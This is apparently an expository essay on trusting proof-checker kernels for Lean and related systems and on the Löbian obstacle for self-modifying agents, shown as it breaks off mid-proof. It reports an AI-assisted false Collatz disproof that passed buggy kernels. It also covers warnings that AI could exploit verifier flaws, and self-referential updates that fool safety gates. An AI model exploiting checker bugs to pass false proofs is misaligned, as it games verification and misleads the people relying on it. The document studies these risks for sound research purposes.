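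MetaRocq is a checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. Its developers assume that reduction, the process of simplifying an expression step by step, always terminates. This assumption implies that Rocq is consistent, because any proof of a contradiction could be fully simplified, and one can show that no fully simplified expression proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove the assumption if Rocq is consistent. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq also takes for granted the part of Rocq that decides which recursive definitions are allowed.

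### How strong Lean's logic is

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The kernel computes the expression's type and compares it with the statement. Types belong to a sequence of universes, each containing the one before.

Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate between set theory and the kind of type theory Lean uses. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recommends this translation as reassurance for mathematicians used to sets. Lean's universes correspond to inaccessible cardinals, which are uncountable sizes that cannot be reached by taking the power set of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets built up below an inaccessible cardinal form a model of ZFC, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

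Let ZFC∞ be ZFC plus, for each natural number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Werner's translation shows that Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles for any given n. In the other direction, Mario Carneiro constructed a model of Lean's logic in 2019 using the axioms of ZFC∞. So Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC∞ is.

Two systems can be equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent if the other is, and still prove different theorems. ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, but if ZFC is consistent, the second proves a false sentence, ¬Con(ZFC). *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean and ZFC∞ have exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Anyone who accepts the axioms of ZFC∞ can therefore trust any Lean proof that there are infinitely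 many twin primes. Lean's consistency alone would not be enough to justify that trust.

The proof has to account for the two systems' different definitions of the natural numbers. In Lean, they are a type generated by zero and the successor operation, while in set theory they are particular finite sets.

1. Suppose ZFC∞ proves φ. The proof uses only finitely many inaccessibles, so φ holds in one of the models of set theory that Lean can build.
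2. Bresolin and Mamino show in Lean that the numbers of this model match Lean's own numbers, and likewise for sets of numbers. Lean therefore proves φ about its own numbers.
3. Conversely, suppose Lean proves φ. In Carneiro's model, each false statement corresponds to the empty set and each true one to a set with a single element. A proof of φ corresponds to an element, so φ holds in the model, whose numbers match those of set theory.

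The second step needs justification because Lean can also build a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). That model's "numbers" include a code for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, which doesn't exist among Lean's own numbers.

Lean can prove that large parts of its own logic are consistent, much as PA can. For the part of Lean with any fixed number of universes, Carneiro's model needs only finitely many inaccessibles, so ZFC∞ proves that part consistent. This consistency claim is a sentence about numbers, so by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem Lean proves it too. Every Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so if all these parts are consistent, Lean is too. Lean therefore cannot prove that they all are, unless it is inconsistent.

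Logicians had expected Lean without its axiom of choice to be much weaker than ZF. Werner represents a set as a tree with one branch for each element. By ZF's axiom of replacement, if each element of a set is paired with exactly one object, those objects form a set. Building the tree for this new set requires a function that gives the object for each element. In Lean, a proof that exactly one such object exists does not in general provide this function, but the axiom of choice does.

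*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that two universes and the law of excluded middle are enough to prove in Lean that ZF is consistent. The proof is about 2,000 lines long and uses a kind of recursion that Lean allows without any axioms. Either this recursion builds all the sets that replacement requires, or some stage in the construction is already a model of ZF. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove even this part of Lean consistent. A full proof that a Lean kernel is safe therefore has to assume more than ZF.

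### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The official kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers posted a repair within an hour of the report.

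The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data type definitions, so it could accept an expression that made no sense. The logic was not at fault. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the mistake, but a program can send definitions to the kernel directly. Nanoda did make the missing check, but the false proof had passed a week-old copy with an unrelated error that the current version no longer contained. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's error.

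Paulson was sceptical of independent checkers. Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other programs can check it, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had also failed in the Collatz case. He prefers kernels with very few principles, from which users derive everything else. In HOL Light and Isabelle, definitions of data types and recursive functions lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in handling them cannot produce a contradiction.

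Lean's history somewhat supports this view. Lean 3 translated complicated data types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and nobody reported a soundness error in its kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed, and the July error was in that code.

De Moura, writing two days after Paulson, describes the kind of case Paulson had not seen. After the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to search the official kernel and found several more errors, all of which Nanoda caught. The Collatz proof also needed two different errors, one in each program.

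How much protection a second checker gives depends on how independent it is. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same error as the official kernel because he had closely followed the official code. And when someone is searching for a proof that passes two checkers, the chance that both fail can't be found simply by multiplying their separate chances of failing. Joachim Breitner gives a reason to worry about such searches in *Riemann con leche* (2026): AI models have become good at finding kernel errors, and they also write very large proofs. But he has not seen an agent try to exploit an error in Lean unless asked to.

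### Verified checkers for Lean

Lean4lean is a proof checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean, so one can prove things about it in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and in Carneiro's tests it took 20 to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has been working on a proof that Lean4lean implements Lean's logic.

Lean4lean cannot use MetaRocq's assumption that reduction terminates, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found an expression that reduces forever under the rules of logics like Lean's. Lean4lean limits the number of nested calls to its main functions, normally to 1,000, and reports failure when it reaches the limit. It may therefore reject a correct proof, but the limit cannot make it accept a wrong one.

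The work has already uncovered an error in the official kernel. Carneiro could not prove that a function correctly reports whether an expression contains certain variables. For a very deeply nested expression, a counter overflowed and the function reported that there were none. Working backwards from the failed proof, he found a way to derive a contradiction. He also found a mistake in a lemma of his own 2019 thesis. The mistake does not affect the model of Lean's logic, but some results he needs to verify the checker are now only conjectures. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (October 2026) expected the verification to be finished within a few months.

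Meanwhile, Breitner wanted a faster solution, so in late July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory. Whenever it simplified an expression, for example, it would also have to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. A proof about the checker itself avoids this extra work because it covers every future run.

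The result was con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems, and the correctness theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows Carneiro's, in which a proof of a contradiction would have to be an element of the empty set. An environment with such a proof therefore has no model, and con-leche cannot accept it if the set theory is consistent.

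The official Lean kernel checked this theorem. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so an error in Lean's compiler could still make the running program behave differently. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A compiler error would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to make both checkers accept an invalid proof, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

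A mistake outside the kernel was also found in practice. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The cause was an error in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and it affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### When the old kernel checks the new one

Errors in the official kernel motivated con-leche, yet that kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This is circular, but it still reduces what people have to trust. If people used only the official kernel, any future proof could exploit an undiscovered error in it. With con-leche, such an error matters only if it affected the check of con-leche's own correctness proof. That proof is a single text, which people can check again with other kernels and after each repair to the official one.

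The correctness proof could rely on a kernel error by accident, or because the AI that wrote the proof exploited it. Checking the proof with other kernels helps in both cases, unless they have the same error.

Extra kernels do not help if Lean's logic is inconsistent. Lean could then prove con-leche's theorem even if the theorem were false, and every correct Lean kernel would accept the proof. Evidence that the logic is consistent has to come from outside Lean. Carneiro's 2019 model is an argument on paper that people can examine without using Lean, although it does not directly cover some features that Lean 4 added. Bresolin and Mamino point out that someone could also formalise the model in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory, and verify a Lean kernel there. This would require trusting Isabelle's kernel and the assumption of inaccessible cardinals, but not Lean.

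The correctness theorem could also be stated wrongly. For example, if its definition of a model were too weak, con-leche might satisfy the theorem and still accept a contradiction. No kernel would detect this, so people have to read the definitions.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files. On the day of the announcement, Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked them with the help of Claude Code and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. The copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so no one had changed the definition of the zeta function to make the theorem easier.

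The version of Lean that compiled the files, 4.33.1, still had the string error that Ilunga describes, and malicious code in a Lean file could in principle interfere with the check. Exporting the proof avoids both problems. The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte data file that contains no code to run, and other programs can read it. Sutherland reported these results by the evening:

| Checker | Result | Time |
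|---|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | accepted the whole proof | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| nanoda | accepted the whole proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted every compiled file, five of them only with a higher step limit | not given |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to check it | not applicable |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of data type in it. Declining is a safe failure because a verified checker may leave some proofs undecided, as long as it never accepts a false one.

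The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had also accepted the exported proof, and dozens of people had compiled the files. The communities wrote that they had full confidence in the proof's correctness.

Since the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, its truth follows from the Lean proof as long as Lean's logic is consistent. The proof could therefore be wrong only if the logic is inconsistent, an error gets past all these checkers, or the formal statement is wrong. Aaronson had warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's flaws to prove something false. But he also observed that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet had to be retracted, whereas several without one had.

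### Whether the statement means what it should

To compare Alpöge's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, the communities wrote a file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that this was the statement Alpöge had proved. Functions in Lean have a value for every input, so Mathlib has to give the zeta function some value at 1, where it is normally undefined. Mathlib's version therefore adds the condition s ≠ 1 to the usual statement. Number theorists and Lean experts had examined Mathlib's statement carefully.

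The communities were following four tests from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Only the first requires a person to understand the mathematics. As an example of a statement that looks right but isn't, the Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

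This mistake would soon become obvious, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three similar cases. An AI agent reviewed the false statements several times without noticing the problem. It kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger changes, until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends treating repeated failure to prove a statement as a reason to re-examine it.

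A true statement that differs from the intended one is harder to notice, because its proof can be correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main result, for example, is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from that paper. A reader who knows only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think that the checked theorem is the conjecture.

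Authors can make the comparison easier by separating the statement from the proof. *Tiling 3D Space by (Translates of) a Single Polycube is Undecidable* (2026) puts the main theorems and the definitions that readers need to check in one short file. Readers can rely on Lean for the rest, except for definitions the file takes from established libraries.

Checking every definition a theorem depends on is not always practical. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library written by AI. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully, and it considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the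 wrong group, the correct one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could include extra groups and leave the theorem true, so a proof would not reveal the mistake.

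## Agents that must trust a successor's proofs

In Milawa, a user has to supply the proof that justifies each new checker. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would find its own proofs. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change was an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs in a formal system A, whose axioms describe:

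- how the machine's memory changes from one step to the next
- the machine's initial code, including the proof searcher
- what the designers know or assume about the environment
- the machine's utility function, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

A also contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The machine can hold a complete description of its own code without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

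The searcher runs many short programs that construct proofs. They can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as citing an axiom, applying a rule or recording what part of the memory currently contains. This makes it impossible to insert an invalid step. A program can also propose a replacement for the machine's code, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog. The search succeeds when it proves a theorem of the form

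utility of running the switchprog at time t > utility of continuing the present code at time t.

The machine then runs the switchprog at time t, and the switchprog may overwrite nearly everything.

By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if A is consistent, no alternative that the searcher would have found later was worth waiting for. Continuing the present code includes continuing the search, so the right side of the inequality already accounts for all later discoveries. The rewrite is therefore optimal only relative to what the present searcher would have found, not to every possible program.

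The theorem requires A to be sound about inequalities between expected utilities, so the axioms must describe the hardware and the environment correctly. Consistency is not enough, because such an inequality is not in general a Π1 sentence. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit A cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions it would never find a suitable proof.

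The problem is harder when the new code also contains a proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the small effort of installing the change. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them does good. To prove that the faster searcher is better, the machine must therefore prove in A that rewrites justified by proofs in A can be expected to be improvements.

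### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, that takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. One of its options is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T, perhaps on faster hardware. Let S(b) be the sentence "if anyone takes action b, the result is safe".

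1. From the successor's code, the parent can prove in T that the successor takes an action b only if T proves S(b).
2. Before building the successor, the parent must prove that doing so is safe. This requires a proof that S(b) holds for every action b that the successor takes.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, the parent needs □S(b) → S(b) for every b that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it proves S(b). So if T proved the implication for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

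The parent could avoid the problem by predicting each of the successor's actions and proving it safe in advance, but a successor that predictable is not much use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to rely on general facts about the successor's design. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent mind would do. Such reasoning is called Vingean reflection. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors that share it, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

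The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with the reflection principle for T as an added axiom scheme, let T₂ be T₁ with reflection for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor cannot approve another that uses T. Starting with Tₙ allows n generations. Extending the sequence to infinite ordinals still doesn't allow endless generations, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. An agent at stage ω, for example, has to give its successor some finite stage, which fixes the number of remaining generations.

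Each generation also loses theorems. An agent that uses PA with uniform reflection can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but its successor, using PA alone, cannot.

The obstacle remains when knowledge or belief replaces proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics for what an agent knows or believes, including S4, S5 and KD45. Their rules include counterparts of the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem follows once their language allows self-referential sentences. S4 and S5 also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and KD45 assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent. Either assumption then leads to a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

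### An endless sequence of systems

Say that one system trusts another if it proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Parents could go on approving successors forever if there were systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each at least as strong as PA, in which every system trusted the next. (The numbers now count generations, so T₁ is the first successor's system.)

The obvious construction, in which each Tₙ is PA plus reflection for Tₙ₊₁, is inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a proof in T₀ turns it into a proof in T₁, so a contradiction in T₀ would give one in T₁. T₀ can prove this, and its reflection for T₁ lets it prove that T₁ is consistent. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

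Benja Fallenstein, also at MIRI, repaired the construction by attaching a condition to the axioms. Tₙ now has, for every φ, the axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZF is consistent, the condition is true for each particular n, and PA can verify it by calculation, so Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. But to shift proofs from one system to the next, T₀ would have to prove the condition for all n at once. That is Con(ZF), which T₀ cannot prove.

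To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it proved a contradiction. A modest extension of PA with a truth predicate could then prove that T₀ has a false axiom, that T₁ therefore has one too, and so on for every Tₙ. One of these axioms can be false only if its condition is true, so the extension could prove that the condition is true for every n, and hence that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves everything the extension does, so ZF would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent.

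The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is a false Σ1 sentence if ZF is consistent. T₀ can show that if the condition held for every n, shifting proofs would work and lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which is equivalent to ZF being inconsistent.

### The procrastination paradox

Such false theorems can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. In 2013, Yudkowsky described an example he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose some agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Agent n decides at step n, using a system Tₙ that trusts Tₙ₊₁. It searches the proofs up to some generous length for one showing that a later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses it.

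1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
2. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it concludes that in both cases an agent after agent n will press the button.
3. Agent n finds this proof and leaves the button alone.

Every agent reasons this way, so no agent presses the button, although every Tₙ proves that some agent will. "Some later agent presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence, because you can check it by running the agents. So if a program can list a sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, those systems cannot be Σ1-sound.

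An agent that only has to prevent something is in a better position. If its environment is simple enough to simulate, "the accident never happens" is a Π1 sentence. If ZF is consistent, Fallenstein's systems are too, so they prove no false Π1 sentences.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also found a way for parent and successor to use the same system. It adds to T a symbol κ for some natural number but has no axiom that gives the number's value. The resulting system, Tκ, has an axiom for each sentence φ:

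if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose each agent takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. The successor starts one step after its parent. When the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough for the parent, because κ − 1 steps from the successor's start are κ steps from the parent's. If κ is 0, the parent has no further steps to consider. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way.

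If T is sound, the axioms of Tκ are true for every value of κ, by induction. When κ = 0, the new axioms hold because their condition is false. If all the axioms are true when κ = n, then everything that Tκ proves is also true when κ = n, which is what the new axioms require when κ = n + 1. So if Tκ proves an action safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps.

This also prevents endless procrastination. If Tκ proved that someone would press the button within κ steps, this would have to be true even for κ = 0, so someone would have to press it immediately. Asking instead for a proof that someone will press the button within κ + 10 steps would allow a delay of up to ten steps.

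The drawback is having to state the agent's goals in terms of κ. Tκ cannot prove that κ is positive, so it still cannot conclude in general that a sentence that doesn't mention κ is true because it is provable. It is also unclear what an agent that believed the axioms of Tκ would believe about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both of Fallenstein's constructions as technical results, not as proposals for real agents.

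### Reflection in a proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle in HOL4. Like the later verification of Candle, their work assumes something HOL4 cannot prove. They assume that there is a large cardinal, an infinite size big enough to provide a model of the logic inside HOL4. For a given sentence φ, their software proves that φ has the same meaning inside this model as outside it. Every theorem of the logic is true in the model, so if φ is provable, φ holds.

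Kumar had already shown that HOL4 can build a model of its own logic if it has a model of set theory. The new work derives that model of set theory from a simpler axiom, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

HOL4 with the large-cardinal axiom thus proves that ordinary HOL4 is sound, but it does not prove its own soundness. This is one step of the descending chain that the Löbian obstacle allows. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

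### Asking the parent to prove something weaker

Another approach keeps the formal system and changes the condition for approving a successor. The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by forum user cousin_it, explores this with a game. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X loses if it refuses the chocolate or accepts a successor that loses. It wins if every program in every chain of accepted successors takes the chocolate.

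Suppose an agent X accepts a successor Y only if PA proves that Y wins. If PA is sound, X wins, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from accepting a copy of itself.

X could instead accept Y if PA proves the sentence φ, "if X wins, then Y wins". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. If PA proves φ, X accepts Y, and then X can win only if Y wins, which is what φ states. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ, whatever Y is.

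The rule that works is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. A program that refuses chocolate loses in one step, a program that accepts such a program loses in two, and so on. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer works. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps, but the rule needs a proof that Y cannot lose within n + 1.

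With this rule, X accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner. X also wins, by induction. It takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If it cannot lose within n steps, then neither can any successor it accepts, provided that PA is sound, so X cannot lose within n + 1 steps. This argument cannot be carried out in PA, because it assumes that PA is sound. The designers have to supply that assumption. X proves only that a successor is no worse than X.

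James Payor found a different condition for the same game in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). A program is called good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good. The diagonal lemma allows the definition to refer to itself. Let X be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. T can easily prove that X is good, since X's rule lets it accept only successors that T proves are good. So X accepts itself. If T is sound, every good program wins.

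Like Milawa's users, X has to establish only that proofs will exist, not that their conclusions will be true. Small changes to the definition can make it useless. If we called an action acceptable when it is safe or when T proves that it is acceptable, then provable acceptability would imply acceptability, and by Löb's theorem every action would be acceptable. Payor's definition avoids this because every program in the chain must also take the chocolate.

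Payor describes the method as brittle. X does not accept a program that approves Y based on a proof that a proof of Y's goodness exists. For X to accept it, T would have to infer "T proves that Y is good" from "T proves that T proves that Y is good", which is another instance of reflection.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds to PA a predicate for assertible sentences. It also changes the logic by not assuming that every sentence is either assertible or not. If the resulting system proves only true sentences of arithmetic, it can in effect verify its own soundness in terms of assertibility.

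This lets an agent rely on another agent's judgement that a particular action is justified. Approving a successor is harder, because the parent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make later. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite some of its code.

### Objections to the obstacle

A parent that stays in charge can check each proof when the successor produces it, so it needs no reflection principle. People do the same when they use a proof assistant to check a proof written by an AI system. But the parent has to keep running and check proofs as fast as the successor needs them. This is impossible for a Gödel machine that overwrites its own proof checker, because no parent remains to check the proofs.

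The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects to equating trust with provable soundness. People rely on their reasoning without having proved it sound, and no system of symbols can guarantee that its conclusions fit the world. For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling can reason flawlessly and still reach false conclusions about a game. The post therefore suggests that an agent's belief in the soundness of its logic L should lie outside L and be tested and revised by experience. The agent could then accept a successor's proofs in L for the same reason it accepts its own.

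A commenter on the post points out that an agent that believes L is sound and acts on that belief is in effect using a stronger system, L′. The agent can trust a successor that reasons only in L, but not one that has the same belief and so also uses L′. The commenter also asks what the agent would do differently, which the post leaves open.

The post is right that the obstacle gives no reason to doubt T. Designers can have good grounds for believing T is sound even though T cannot prove it. But that belief can affect which successors an agent approves only if some rule in the agent uses it. If that rule is a further axiom or rule of inference, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system.

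### Tests in place of proofs

Practical self-improving systems do not try to prove that their changes are improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the new versions on programming benchmarks. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces the proofs with test results.

Tests do not need a reflection principle, but they also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. An update can run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts an update that does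 not raise the score or rejects one that does.

Moser and colleagues prove similar results for gates that use randomness and for programs that only have to find one improvement among a list of proposals. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

These results rule out a gate that accepts every improvement and never accepts a harmful update. They still allow a gate that accepts an update only after finding a proof, in a sound system, that the update is an improvement. Like a Gödel machine, such a gate would accept nothing harmful but miss some improvements.

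If each test has a time limit and there are finitely many proposals, a program can run every test and pick an update with a better score. But the score then measures only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true one.

Over many updates, even rare mistakes add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that classify modifications as safe or dangerous with some probability of error. If the chance of accepting a dangerous modification at step n falls in proportion to 1/n^p for some p > 1, the total risk stays finite, but in the paper's model the classifier cannot also keep accepting useful modifications indefinitely. The number of improvements a verifier accepts, by contrast, can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

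*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the Löbian obstacle as a limit on recursive self-improvement. Instead of exact self-verification, it requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Some recent tiling results concern agents that compare expected utilities without needing to prove that an action is safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

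One version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

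UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately. The main theorem about it respects the Vingean principle, meaning that the agent knows what rule it will use to make later decisions but not what it will decide. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. For example, each self-modification may change the response to only one observation, and knowing its response to one observation must not change which response the agent considers best for another.

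The most doubtful assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it can evaluate now, although it does not know which option it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns from experience, the average error tends to zero under further conditions. One version assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are statistically independent. Another doesn't assume independence but requires the agent to explore its environment.

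An average that tends to zero still allows occasional errors, and a single mistaken self-modification could be permanent. Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never observes all the consequences in finite time. They therefore expect that even the most realistic tiling theorems will have to restrict self-modification in some way.

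## Self-trust in terms of probability

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a proof search like FairBot's either finds a proof within its limit or gives no information. A reasoner can instead hold degrees of belief, as mathematicians did about the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof of November 2026. To trust its own reasoning, such a reasoner needs something like "if I will later consider φ 95% likely, then φ is at least 95% likely" in place of "if T proves φ, then φ".

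### Probabilities that describe themselves

Let Pr assign a probability to every sentence in the language of a system T. Pr is coherent if there is a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of T such that Pr(φ) is the total probability of the extensions that contain φ. Now add a symbol for Pr to the language so that sentences can refer to their own probabilities.

Ideally, the sentence "Pr(φ) = p" would have probability 1 whenever Pr(φ) = p, but the diagonal lemma makes this impossible. It gives a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If Pr(G) were 1, then "Pr(G) = 1" would have probability 1, and because it refutes G, Pr(G) would have to be 0. If Pr(G) were some p below 1, then "Pr(G) = p" would have probability 1, and because it implies G, Pr(G) would have to be 1.

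In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by allowing a margin. Their condition is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that every consistent T has a coherent Pr that satisfies it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable.

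Let H be a liar sentence, equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1/2". If Pr(H) were below 1/2, the condition would give probability 1 to "Pr(H) < 1/2" and therefore to H, a contradiction. If Pr(H) were above 1/2, the condition would give H probability 0, also a contradiction. So Pr(H) is exactly 1/2. Pr gives probability 1 to "Pr(H) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to the same statement with any smaller margin around 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to "Pr(H) < 1/2".

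The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

1. For any coherent Pr, let F(Pr) be the set of coherent functions that describe Pr correctly. A function Pr′ belongs to F(Pr) if it gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b" whenever this is true.
2. F(Pr) is never empty. Take a model of T, let the new symbol stand for the actual values of Pr, and give probability 1 to the sentences true in this model and 0 to the rest.
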